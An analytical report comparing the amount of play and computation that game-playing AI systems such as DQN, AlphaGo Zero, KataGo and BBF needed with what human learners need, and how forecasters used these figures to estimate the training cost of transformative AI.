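Most direct comparisons between human and machine learners use simple video games, which people can learn in minutes. Lake and colleagues looked at DQN, a DeepMind program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. DQN had 924 hours of play on each game, almost 500 times as much as the professional games tester it was compared with, who practised each for about two hours. DQN matched or beat human performance on 29 of the games.

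DQN did badly at Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After its 924 hours, it scored less than 10% as much as the tester. Later versions reached 83% and 96%, but they also learned slowly. One scored 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on video, and both then beat the tester's average score within 20 minutes. The test was informal, and both players were highly motivated.

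*Human Learning in Atari*, a larger study by Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, found much the same. In it, 127 people recruited online each played one unfamiliar Atari game for at least 15 minutes. There were four games, two that suited people and two at which DDQN, an improved version of DQN, eventually did better. Players reached the tester's level within 15 minutes in three of the four. In all four, they took a few minutes to pass the score DDQN had reached after 115 hours, a gap of roughly a thousandfold.

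One objection is that the people were not really beginners, because they could already recognise objects and guess a game's goal. Lake and colleagues accept this and say it is their point, since people "never start completely from scratch".

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps players by preventing them from using it. They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, fetches a key and opens a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and rules. A separate group of 120 people played each version, without instructions about the goal.

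| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with a different texture on every platform and ladder | 7.6 | 14.8 |
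| No useful visual cues at all | About 20 | About 40 |

Knowing what a key or a spike does helped players, but some more general assumptions helped more. Players did worst when they could not tell which parts of the screen were objects, or could not assume that things that look alike behave alike. When every visual cue was removed, they took about 11 times as long as in the original game and moved almost at random.

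No learning program could solve that game, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one to compare people with machines. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses. A program designed to seek out unfamiliar situations needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. When the researchers replaced the familiar pictures with meaningless textures, the program still needed about 4 million key presses but people needed 6,500, so the ratio fell to about 600.

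If hiding every cue would also slow people elevenfold in the smaller game, the gap there would fall from 1,300 to about 120. Visual knowledge would then explain a good part of the gap, but far from all of it. The factor of 11 probably understates how much the players' knowledge helped them. Many people gave up on the hardest version before finishing, even though the researchers more than doubled the pay. Those who finished still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. Rotating the game's gravity or reversing the keys, with the pictures intact, raised the average time from 1.8 minutes to about 3.

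One could also test the explanation the opposite way, by giving human knowledge to a machine. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues did this with a program called EMPA in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). EMPA starts by assuming that a game consists of types of object, with fixed rules for what happens when two of them touch. It tracks which sets of rules would explain what it has seen. If it has never seen two types of object touch, it plans how to bring them together. Once it has a likely set of rules, it uses them to simulate the game and work out how to win.

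The researchers tested EMPA, DDQN and 300 people on 90 small games. Every object was a plain block of colour, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by sight. Each player's score was the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA scored within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN scored less than a hundredth of the human score on 67 games and less than a thousandth on 45. In one game, people and EMPA could fetch a key and reach the exit on every level within 500 steps. DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four of the five levels and had not won the remaining level after a million steps.

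So the right assumptions can remove most of a thousandfold gap, at least in these games. But EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, while DDQN had to learn from the screen. The rules EMPA could consider also came from the description language that the researchers used to write the games. A review on the Alignment Forum, *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, argues that the researchers tuned the whole method to their own set of games and that it would not be feasible on real Atari games. EMPA is therefore good evidence that prior knowledge can cut the play needed by a factor of 1,000, but it is poor evidence that savings this large are typical.

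Practice at similar games gives a program only a little of this advantage. Lake and colleagues describe a program that first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks. On some new games, it then needed 1 to 2 million frames to reach scores that would otherwise have taken 4 or 5 million. People could reach those scores in a few minutes.

It is unclear how much prior knowledge helps at expert level. Knowing that keys open doors saves a beginner several minutes, which is trivial next to 10,000 hours of practice. More general abilities, such as working out why a plan failed, could keep helping for years. Knowledge of familiar objects should help more in Dota 2, which has towers, weapons and enemies, than in Go, where the stones do not resemble anything. The ratio of machine to human experience is indeed much higher in Dota 2, but this may have little to do with prior knowledge, because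 AlphaGo Zero searched before every move and OpenAI Five did not.

### What a learner gets from each game

The result of a game of Go carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. In a record of an expert's game, if each move is a choice among about 250 options, it carries up to eight bits, and a 150-move game carries up to 1,200. The useful amount is smaller because many moves are easy to predict, but someone who studies a good game record clearly learns much more than they would from the final score alone. A teacher can also explain the reasons for the moves.

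In a small test of how much instruction helps, Tsividis and colleagues let one group read the original manual for the game Frostbite before playing and showed another group an 86-second video of a competent player. People without either scored 356 points on average in their first game. Those who watched the video scored 1,144, and those who read the manual scored 1,848. People normally reached a score of around 1,000 after about five minutes of play.

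Reading the manual is a big advantage for a beginner but explains only a small part of the overall gap. If it saves five of the 15 or so minutes a person needs to reach the tester's level, it cuts the necessary play by about a third. DDQN needed hundreds of times as much play as people who had no manual.

In the same experiment, a third group played with blurred birds and fish, and their scores did not differ significantly. Dubey and colleagues found that people took more than twice as long when they could not recognise objects. The two results are compatible because the players in the blurred game could still see where the objects were and recognise the ice floes and igloo. Birds in Frostbite also push the player around, which few people would guess from what they know about real birds.

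More frequent rewards do not seem to be enough to close the gap. DQN received points for each ice floe it landed on, and OpenAI Five received intermediate rewards, yet both were among the learners that used play least efficiently. They might have needed even more play without these rewards, but neither program received an explanation of what it had done wrong.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues that a program with a richer source of information can learn from about as many games as a person does. By his estimate, a senior Go professional might play 10 games a day for 30 years, or about 110,000 games. The original AlphaGo learned from 160,000 human games, only about one and a half times as many.

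The human total is uncertain. Lake and colleagues' figure of 50,000 games for Lee Sedol would make AlphaGo's total about three times his. But professionals also replay published games, which might take 5 to 15 minutes each. An hour a day of this for 20 years would add 30,000 to 90,000 games. All these figures support Cannell's claim that the two totals are similar.

AlphaGo also played about 31 million games against itself before it beat Fan Hui. Lake and colleagues put the total at 100 million or more by the time it faced Lee Sedol, at least 2,000 times as many as Lee had played. Cannell's comparison shows that a network can learn a good deal from a human-sized collection of games, and AlphaStar was already better than most ranked players after imitation alone. But in both cases the program needed far more play to reach expert level.

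AlphaGo Zero's results suggest that a better learning signal can greatly reduce the amount of play needed, even without human games. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee had learned from 100 million games, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 2.5 million, a fortyfold reduction. AlphaGo's value network had learned from one position per game, while AlphaGo Zero's search gave it something to learn from at every move. DeepMind also changed the network's design, so the better signal cannot account for the whole reduction.

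Producing this signal took a lot of computation. By the time AlphaGo Zero overtook the older program, it had used about five times as much computation as the older program used in its entire training. It needed less play because it used more computation on each game.

### Why nobody economised on play

A human player has only one lifetime to practise, but a company that wants more games can rent more chips. At rental prices, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run cost roughly $750,000, or about 15 cents for each of its 4.9 million games. OpenAI Five played an average of 250 years of Dota 2 a day. The companies were trying to build the strongest player they could, and they would get no credit for using fewer games.

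Standard programs such as DDQN could hardly have matched human learning speed, because their designers had not tried to make them learn that fast. The programs begin by choosing actions at random to find out what happens. Most people finished the 90 small games within 1,000 actions, and Tsividis and colleagues point out that the programs were still acting randomly at that point.

Some of the play also trained systems whose design was still changing. Rerun, OpenAI's second Dota 2 training run, started with the finished design and took about a fifth as much computation as the first. The original network was smaller for part of its training, when each hour of play took less computation. Rerun therefore probably used no more than a fifth as much play, which would reduce the experience ratio from 39,000 to about 7,600.

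Network size may matter more. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a small network on many games or a large one on few. Neumann and Gros (2022) looked for the best balance in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained AlphaZero-style programs of many sizes on two simple board games, Connect Four and Pentago, and measured their strength in matches among about 2,000 of the resulting players.

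They defined playing strength so that a tenfold increase is worth 400 Elo points. The best network size for a given budget then follows from two measurements:

1. When programs trained for as long as was useful, strength grew in proportion to *N*^0.88, where *N* is the number of parameters in the network.
2. When each program had the best network size for its budget, strength grew in proportion to *C*^0.55, where *C* is the training compute.
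3. Both must hold for the best programs, so *N*^0.88 grows in proportion to *C*^0.55. The best network size is therefore proportional to *C*^(0.55/0.88), or about *C*^0.62.

With ten times the compute, a developer should make the network about 4.2 times larger and have it play about 2.4 times as much. Larger networks also learned more from the same amount of play, consistently beating smaller ones trained on the same number of positions.

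By this rule, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much too small. Neumann and Gros estimate that, if the rule applies to Go, chess and shogi, networks up to 100 times larger would have produced stronger players with the same training compute. With a network 100 times larger, AlphaGo Zero's longer run would have had about 290,000 games instead of 29 million, which is six times as many as Lee Sedol played. At the central estimate of the brain's computing rate, such a network would have done about a quarter as much computation per game as a human brain.

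The training curves offer some support for this. Both programs improved very little towards the end of their runs, while Neumann and Gros found that the most efficient use of compute is to stop training long before progress levels off. The compute used for the late games could probably have been better used to train a larger network.

A small network still had an advantage in matches, where a program has limited time for each move and can examine more positions with a smaller network. DeepMind may have given up some training efficiency to get a faster player.

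The factor of 100 is also a long extrapolation. Connect Four and Pentago are tiny compared with Go, and Neumann and Gros used a simpler type of network than DeepMind did. Their follow-up paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), found that larger networks do not always help. In checkers and Oware, a board game played with seeds, programs improved as their networks grew, up to a point, and then got worse. Perfect play does not explain the decline, since Oware programs trained with different settings became stronger still.

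The likely reason is that games of checkers and Oware tend to end in a fairly small set of positions, so these positions appear very often in the training data. The largest networks predicted these late positions better but became worse at the early ones, where good moves matter more. Go may avoid the problem because its board, like Connect Four's, fills up in a huge number of ways, but Neumann and Gros did not test Go.

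### How much of the gap each cause explains

The table lists the factor by which each cause seems to change the amount of play. Multiplying the factors together would exaggerate their combined effect, because the causes overlap. For example, a player who already knows what a key is for needs less feedback to learn how to use it.

| Cause | Evidence | Effect on the amount of play |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | People without visual cues in a platform game | 11 times |
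| Prior knowledge | EMPA and DDQN on 90 small games | Often 100 to 1,000 times |
| Learning signal | People who read the Frostbite manual | Perhaps 1.5 times |
| Learning signal | AlphaGo Zero compared with AlphaGo | Up to 40 times |
| Designers' choice | OpenAI's second Dota 2 run | About 5 times |
| Designers' choice | Larger networks for AlphaGo Zero | Up to 100 times, if the rule holds for Go |

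In Go, the designers' choice of network size could explain most of the gap. A network ten times larger, trained with the same compute, would have reduced the gap from a factor of 50 to about 5. Lee's years of lessons and study could easily account for the rest. His general knowledge of the world probably helped him much less than it would have in a video game.

Dota 2 is harder to explain. Allowing for the second run leaves a factor of 7,600, and removing a factor of 11 for visual knowledge reduces that to about 700. Coaching and a larger network might explain some of the rest, but neither has been measured for Dota 2. If prior knowledge as a whole accounts for a factor of 1,000, as it seems to in about half of the small games, only a factor of about 8 remains of the 7,600. I therefore guess that prior knowledge is the largest cause in Dota 2, although the evidence comes from games that people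 learn in minutes.

The designers' choice is the easiest of the three to test, because developers can limit how much a program plays and try to make it learn faster. They later did this with considerable success.

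## How far training costs fell after the milestones

The first program to reach a milestone usually uses more computation than later programs need, so the ratio of training computation to a human learner's brain computation falls over time. In 2019, two years after AlphaGo Zero, the open-source program KataGo became superhuman at Go with less than a fortieth of the computation used in AlphaGo Zero's longer training run. Under the central estimate of the brain's computation rate, that is no more than about a tenth of the computation in a human expert's 10,000 hours of practice. On Atari games, the amount of play needed to reach a given score fell about 500-fold in eight years, but the computation needed fell much less.

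### Repeating a milestone

Researchers can measure this kind of progress by fixing a level of skill and counting the computation later systems need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. For games, they estimated that AlphaZero needed 8 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero, and that Rerun, OpenAI's second Dota 2 run, needed 5 times less than OpenAI Five.

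The eightfold figure for Go is probably much too high. OpenAI estimated that AlphaZero's whole run took 4.4 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero's, then multiplied by 700,000/390,000 because AlphaZero drew level after 390,000 of its 700,000 updates. But the 4.4 only makes sense for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. Dividing that run's 1,860 petaFLOP/s-days by 4.4 gives 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, in line with the other estimates for AlphaZero. DeepMind compared AlphaZero with the three-day version, which had used far less computation. Counting operations the same way for both programs gives 2 × 10^22 FLOP for the three-day run and 2.4 × 10^22 for AlphaZero at update 390,000, so by this count AlphaZero saved no computation.

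The Dota 2 figure is more reliable, because Berner and colleagues measured both runs with the same method. But Rerun started with the finished design, so the factor of five is an estimate of how much compute was saved by knowing that design from the start, and is little evidence of how fast learning methods were improving.

OpenAI could probably have trained Rerun with less computation over a longer period. In smaller experiments, the team varied the batch size, the amount of play that goes into each update. A batch as large as Rerun's took eight times as much computation per update as the smallest standard one, but training reached a given skill only about 2.5 times sooner, so the larger batch used about three times as much computation overall. With the smaller batch, Berner and colleagues would have expected training to take five months instead of two. That would cut Rerun's compute ratio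 from 0.36 to around 0.1, although they suspected that large batches speed up training more in its later stages, which would make the reduction smaller.

Measuring from the first success also leaves out any reductions in computation that came before it. Hernandez and Brown suggest that enlarging DQN, the early Atari program, until it matched AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo did, or more. Nobody ran that experiment, so the number is a guess, but it is a reason to think that the computation needed for a skill may start falling before any program achieves it.

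### KataGo

The best evidence on Go comes from outside the large AI laboratories. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019), who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, describes training KataGo on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, starting from random play and using no human games. KataGo played 4.2 million games against itself, a fifth as many as AlphaZero. Wu compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had trained on 2,000 GPUs of the same type for about two weeks. KataGo used about a fiftieth of ELF's training computation and won 239 of 400 games against it when both searched equally far.

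KataGo used the same basic loop of self-play and search as AlphaZero. To find out how much compute each of KataGo's changes saved, Wu removed them one at a time and measured how much longer a two-day run would take to reach the same strength.

| Change | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Mixing fast and full searches | 1.37 times as long |
| Trying unlikely moves, then removing the bad ones from the training targets | 1.25 |
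| Letting each part of the network use information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts, such as marking stones that a standard tactic can capture | 1.55 |

KataGo searched fully on a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, which addresses a conflict in AlphaZero's design. The part of the network that predicts the winner gets one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The part that suggests moves benefits from long searches, because a short search rarely improves on the network's first guess. KataGo therefore learned to suggest moves only from the full searches.

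Predicting who owns each point gives the network more to learn from in the same game. If a player loses because of a misjudged corner, the result alone doesn't show that the corner was the cause. Comparing the predicted owner of every point with the actual one shows where the error was. A richer learning signal also helped AlphaGo Zero, but this one takes almost no extra computation.

Multiplying the six factors gives about 9, well short of 50. Wu thinks 9 is too low because several changes were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. KataGo also started with a small network and enlarged it three times, so the early games took little compute. Changes that could work in other games account for a factor of about 3.6 out of the 9. The other changes use facts about Go, although the idea of predicting the parts of a result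 as well as the result itself should transfer.

Wu does not give a total in FLOP, but the published details allow an estimate:

1. The run produced 241 million training positions. Each came from one full search, and on average three quick searches went with it.
2. Together, those four searches took about 900 evaluations of the network in the first two days and up to 1,600 later.
3. Many of the evaluations used the smaller networks. Adjusted for size, the total is equivalent to about 2.2 × 10^11 evaluations of the final network, which is the same size as AlphaZero's.
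4. At 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP each, that comes to 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

This is an upper estimate, since a program can store evaluations and reuse them when a position comes up again. A calculation from the hardware gives 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, using Nvidia's peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s for this GPU and 33% utilisation. KataGo's run therefore took roughly 2–4 × 10^21 FLOP, about a tenth of the computation in AlphaZero's 34-hour Go run. This reduction is smaller than the 50-fold figure because that figure is relative to ELF, which used several times as much computation as AlphaZero.

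| Program | Training FLOP | Ratio to 10,000 hours of practice, brain at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks (2017) | 1.6–2.4 × 10^23 | 4.5–6.7 |
| AlphaZero, 34 hours (2017) | 2–4 × 10^22 | 0.6–1.1 |
| KataGo, all 19 days (2019) | 2–4 × 10^21 | 0.05–0.1 |
| KataGo, first two days | 4 × 10^19 | 0.001 |
| KataGo, networks in use by 2022 | 0.5–1 × 10^23 | 1.5–3 |

The two-day figure matters most for a comparison with people. Wu rates KataGo's network after 1.75 days as roughly a strong professional, and estimates that the first two days took 2.5 billion evaluations of a full-sized network. That is about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 12 hours of a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s. Even if the brain runs at only 10^13 FLOP/s, KataGo used 0.12 times as much computation as a human expert. So for this level of Go, unlike the milestones, the machine used less computation than a human expert across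 the plausible range of brain speeds, without learning from human games. KataGo had played about a million games by then, 20 times as many as Lee Sedol, and more than half of them were on smaller boards.

The 0.001 figure has two limitations. Wu inferred the professional rating from games against other programs, and KataGo turned out to have a weakness in handling surrounded groups. The figure also leaves out the work of everyone who had experimented with AlphaZero's method in the previous two years, including several projects that Wu drew on.

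KataGo's developers kept training after the original run, as the last row of the table shows. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the paper that reported the blind spot, puts the later networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the original run. Assuming the same computation per GPU-day, the ratio is back above one. Professional strength now took less compute to reach, and the developers used more compute to make the program stronger still. Someone who looked only at the strongest Go program of each year would have seen little sign that learning had become more efficient.

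### Atari in two hours

KataGo reduced both the play and the computation needed for training. Research on Atari games focused more directly on reducing play. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 925 hours, while the human tester had two hours. Researchers therefore created the Atari 100k test, which limits a program to 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. At the usual four frames per action, this is 111 minutes of play per game. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the human tester gets 1.

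EfficientZero was the first program to pass the tester on average after two hours of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a mean score of 1.94 and a median of 1.09, compared with 2.20 and 0.96 for DQN after 500 times as much play. EfficientZero was a modified version of MuZero, which learns its own model of a game and uses it to search through possible moves. MuZero's median score after the same two hours was only 0.23.

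EfficientZero's most important change was to train its model to match the state it predicted after each action to the state that followed. MuZero's model was trained only to predict rewards, the value of positions and good moves, which gives it very little to learn from in two hours of play. Comparing states provides hundreds of numbers to check at every step, instead of the single number a reward provides. Without this comparison, the median fell from 1.09 to 0.34. The other two changes, predicting total reward over several steps and correcting for outdated experience, mattered less.

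In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) reached a similar level without any search. Their program, BBF, belongs to the same family as DQN but has a much larger network and learns from each piece of experience many more times. Such heavy reuse usually fails on its own because the network fits too closely to a small amount of early play. To prevent this, BBF partly resets its network at intervals and relearns from the stored play. BBF improved as its network grew, whereas an earlier program with milder resets got worse.

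All the programs in this table had two hours of play per game. The scores are averages over the middle half of the runs, which limits the effect of a few very high results.

| Program | GPU-hours per game | Average score (tester = 1) | Games above the tester, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 84 | 0.50 | 9 |
| SR-SPR | 6 | 0.63 | 9 |
| EfficientZero | 34 | 1.02 | 14 |
| BBF | 5 | 1.05 | 12 |

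"Human-level" is generous for both of the last two. BBF scored 371 at Breakout, where the tester scored 30, but 40 at Private Eye, where the tester scored almost 70,000. At Frostbite, it reached about half the tester's score. As of 2023, no program had matched the tester on all 26 games without far more than two hours of play.

The tester's scores are also a weak standard. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, argues that they understate what people can do and that programs should have to beat human world records. Ordinary players in the study by Tsividis and colleagues usually matched the tester within 15 minutes. A program that needs two hours is still about eight times slower, but DQN was several hundred times slower.

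Schwarzer and colleagues also tested BBF on 29 Atari games outside the 26 to which researchers may have tuned their programs. They added a rule that sometimes repeated the previous action in place of the chosen one. These games were harder for every program, but BBF still roughly matched DQN with one five-hundredth of the play.

### The rate of improvement

The play needed fell 500-fold between early 2015 and mid-2023, so it halved about every 11 months. This agrees well with an estimate made before either program existed. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used published training curves to find how many frames each new program needed to match an older one. Sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on which older program set the standard, and every 11 months when the standard was DQN.

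Some of that progress came from a change in researchers' goals. Rainbow, a 2017 program, became more than ten times as efficient with small amounts of play when other researchers adjusted its settings, chiefly by making it update more often, while hardly changing the method itself. This supports the view that designers had not previously tried to reduce the amount of play their programs needed. It is also a reason to expect slower progress once they have found the best settings. Dorner warns against extending the trends. One of them, if extended, implied that within six and a half years a program would learn a simulated walking task from a single frame.

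Meanwhile, the most ambitious projects used more play, as KataGo's developers did. The largest number of frames used per Atari game grew 450-fold between 2015 and 2020, to 90 billion, or more than 47 years of play. Dorner attributes roughly half of the improvement in the best scores to this growth and the rest to better methods and more computation per frame.

### Less play, more computation

Because BBF and the human tester had the same amount of play, their experience ratio is about one, and the compute ratio depends only on how much computation each did per second of play. For the human, two hours (7,200 seconds) at 10^15 FLOP/s is 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

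BBF trained for ten hours on half of an Nvidia A100 GPU, equivalent to 18,000 seconds on a whole one. The chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic, from 1.95 × 10^13 FLOP/s for standard 32-bit numbers to 3.12 × 10^14 for 16-bit ones. At 33% utilisation, the run took between 1.2 × 10^17 and 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP. The compute ratio is therefore about 0.02 to 0.3 at the central brain rate, and 0.0002 to 26 across the full range. EfficientZero used about seven times as many GPU-hours for the same amount of play and a similar score, so its ratio could be around seven times higher if its GPUs were comparable.

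Neither figure shows that the machine is the better learner, because the tester's two hours leave out everything learned before them.

The amount of play fell much more than the amount of computation. DQN updated its network once every four actions, for a total of 12.5 million updates over 925 hours of play. BBF made eight updates per action, about 30 times DQN's rate, for a total of 800,000. It played 500 times less than DQN but made only 16 times fewer updates, and each one adjusted a larger network.

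A learner with little experience has to learn more from each piece of it, and most ways of doing so take computation. BBF trains repeatedly on stored play. EfficientZero searches through predicted futures before acting, and later searches again from stored positions to improve its training targets. A developer who minimises the experience ratio may therefore raise the compute ratio.

Extra computation cannot always make up for less play, however. When OpenAI's Dota 2 team trained on the same data two or three times, learning took about twice as long, and at eight times the program might not have learned to play competently at all. Its method needed data from a nearly current version of the network, and it learned more slowly if the data was even a few minutes old. DQN and its descendants can learn from much older play, and Dorner found that almost all the gains in sample efficiency came from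 methods that can do this. Nobody has shown that resets and heavy reuse of data would work for a game as long as Dota 2.

The exchange is most valuable where practice is slow, as with physical robots, which break and cannot run faster than real time. In simulated robot control, sample efficiency doubled every 4 to 9 months on tasks where the program sees only camera images. After 100,000 steps of practice on each of three such tasks, EfficientZero roughly matched or beat a standard program that received exact positions instead of images. But Dorner found that although researchers had proposed several benchmarks for physical robots by 2020, they had used them too rarely to measure a trend.

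## How forecasters used game results to estimate the cost of transformative AI

Forecasters have drawn opposite conclusions from the same few game-playing systems. Between 2018 and 2022, four of them estimated the compute needed to train very capable AI from the computation a human brain performs while learning. Their estimates ranged from under 10^24 to about 10^28 FLOP. The range comes from uncertainty about the brain's compute rate and disagreement about whether a large, general system would need far more experience than a person, as the game-playing systems did. Two of the forecasters also made far higher estimates from other starting points, such as brain-sized neural networks and evolutionary history.

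### A brain that plays 2.5 million games of Go

In 2018, Carey asked when the largest training runs would match the computation of a human brain. OpenAI had just reported that the compute used in the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.5 months. Carey extended this trend and marked three milestones on it, each a candidate for the compute needed to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the wide range of things people can).

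The lowest milestone is a brain's computation over an 18-year childhood. This assumes that a machine can learn as efficiently as a child, but AlphaGo Zero needed much more practice than a person. Carey's middle milestone therefore runs the brain for as long as AlphaGo Zero's games would have taken at human speed:

1. AlphaGo Zero had played about 2.5 million games when it overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.
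2. At an hour per game, that is 2.5 million hours, or 285 years, which Carey rounds to 300.
3. Carey's brain estimate was 10^18 FLOP/s. Over 2.5 million hours (9 × 10^9 seconds), this comes to 9 × 10^27 FLOP.
4. At the central rate used here, 10^15 FLOP/s, it comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or nine times the lifetime anchor.

Carey gave dates for his milestones instead of prices, but his figures are enough to estimate what they would have cost. He put AlphaGo Zero's final training run at 1,860 petaFLOP/s-days and about $3 million. The costs in the table are that price scaled up to the compute of each milestone.

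| Milestone | FLOP, brain at 10^18 FLOP/s | Cost in 2018 | FLOP, brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | Cost in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 years of childhood | 5.7 × 10^26 | $11 billion | 5.7 × 10^23 | $11 million |
| 285 years of Go | 9 × 10^27 | $170 billion | 9 × 10^24 | $170 million |

Carey assumed that a large technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, and the US government $200 billion, or 1% of the country's annual output. At his estimate of the brain's computing rate, only the government could have paid for the Go milestone in 2018. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a thousand times lower, the milestone would have cost less than 1% of a company's limit. Carey expected the trend to reach the childhood milestone in about three and a half years and the Go milestone 14 months later. The lower rate makes both dates almost three years earlier.

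His game count comes from AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, while his compute figure fits only the 40-day run. This doesn't affect the milestone, which depends on the number of games and the brain's rate. But dividing the milestone by his compute figure would make it seem that a brain uses 56 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero over the same games, when the ratio for the three-day run is about 900. Using the 40-day run's 29 million games would raise the milestone to 10^26 FLOP, but AlphaGo Zero was already superhuman for most of those games.

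The Go milestone combines the amount of practice a machine needs with the amount of computation a brain does per hour, and no known learner has both. AlphaGo Zero probably needed so many games partly because its network was small, and a network as large as a brain might need fewer.

Carey thought the milestone could be too low because general intelligence should take more examples to learn than Go. A general system has to consider a wider range of dependencies and learn a more complex relationship between its actions and their results. The Median Group, from whose model he took his game count, allowed for this with a separate "difficulty ratio". Carey suggested estimating the ratio by comparing how much experience different solved problems had required, then extrapolating to general intelligence.

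Carey also had reasons to think the milestone was too high. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go, while a general system might start with a lot of existing knowledge. His example was the original AlphaGo, though his comparison leaves out its self-play games. He also pointed out that simulating a brain may take much more computation than the brain itself uses. Replacing 10^18 with 10^15 FLOP/s already corrects for much of this difference, so a forecaster who uses the lower rate shouldn't discount for it again.

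Carey's highest milestone was a simulation of the evolution of nervous systems. This would require between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, assuming 10^25 neurons alive at any time, a billion years of evolution and between 1 and 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. He guessed that AGI would take less than this, because human designers provide most of the learning algorithm with almost no computation. He thought AGI could arrive before or after the trend reached the Go milestone.

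### The lifetime anchor and its thousandfold increase

The lifetime anchor comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report on transformative AI (TAI). Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also published Carlsmith's work on the brain. She asked how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train one model that would transform the economy if many copies of it were at work.

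She considered six hypotheses, each with its own median estimate, and gave each a probability.

| Hypothesis | What it starts from | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^27, later raised to 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
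| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The three neural network hypotheses differ in horizon length, which is how much experience a learner needs before it gets a useful signal about whether it did well. Cotra used games to get a sense of how horizons were changing. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview by Filan (2021), she said that the Atari programs of 2015 took account of only about the next 7 seconds, and the Dota 2 and StarCraft II systems of about the next 5 to 10 minutes. She expected more useful tasks to have even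 longer horizons.

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times AlphaStar's training compute. Cotra thought the true requirement would be higher even if this was the right starting point, and "somewhat arbitrarily" put the median a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. She had four reasons:

- Existing models already learned from far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.
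- She expected a transformative model to be about ten times as large as the brain. A model ten times larger also needs about ten times as much data, which raises its training compute a hundredfold.
- Human technology tends to compare worse with nature on the energy needed to make something (1,000 to 100,000 times worse) than on the energy needed to run it (10 to 1,000 times). Training seemed to her more like making a brain than running one.
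- Babies may be born with useful assumptions about faces, language and physical objects, which a machine would have to learn or its designers would have to build in.

Game-playing systems supplied much of the evidence about how much data training transformative AI would require. Cotra counted 200 human lifetimes of experience for OpenAI Five and 10,000 for AlphaStar. Neither count agrees well with the published figures for how much the systems played.

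| System | Cotra's count of lifetimes | Years of play | Years divided by 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 200 | 45,000 | 1,400 |
| AlphaStar, all 12 agents in training | 10,000 | About 7,500 (rough estimate) | 230 |
| AlphaStar, one agent | – | About 600 (rough estimate) | 19 |

Her count for OpenAI Five is about seven times too low. It would better match Rerun, the second training run, which probably used no more than 280 lifetimes of play. Her count for AlphaStar is more than 40 times too high. She may have made an error like treating all of the league's almost 900 players as if they had trained for the full 44 days, which would give about 17,000 lifetimes, a number similar in size to hers.

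The corrections reverse the order of the two systems but don't change her main claim. She also counted about 100 lifetimes for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which learned from 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The three systems therefore used between 100 and 1,400 lifetimes of experience, still two to three orders of magnitude more than a person has.

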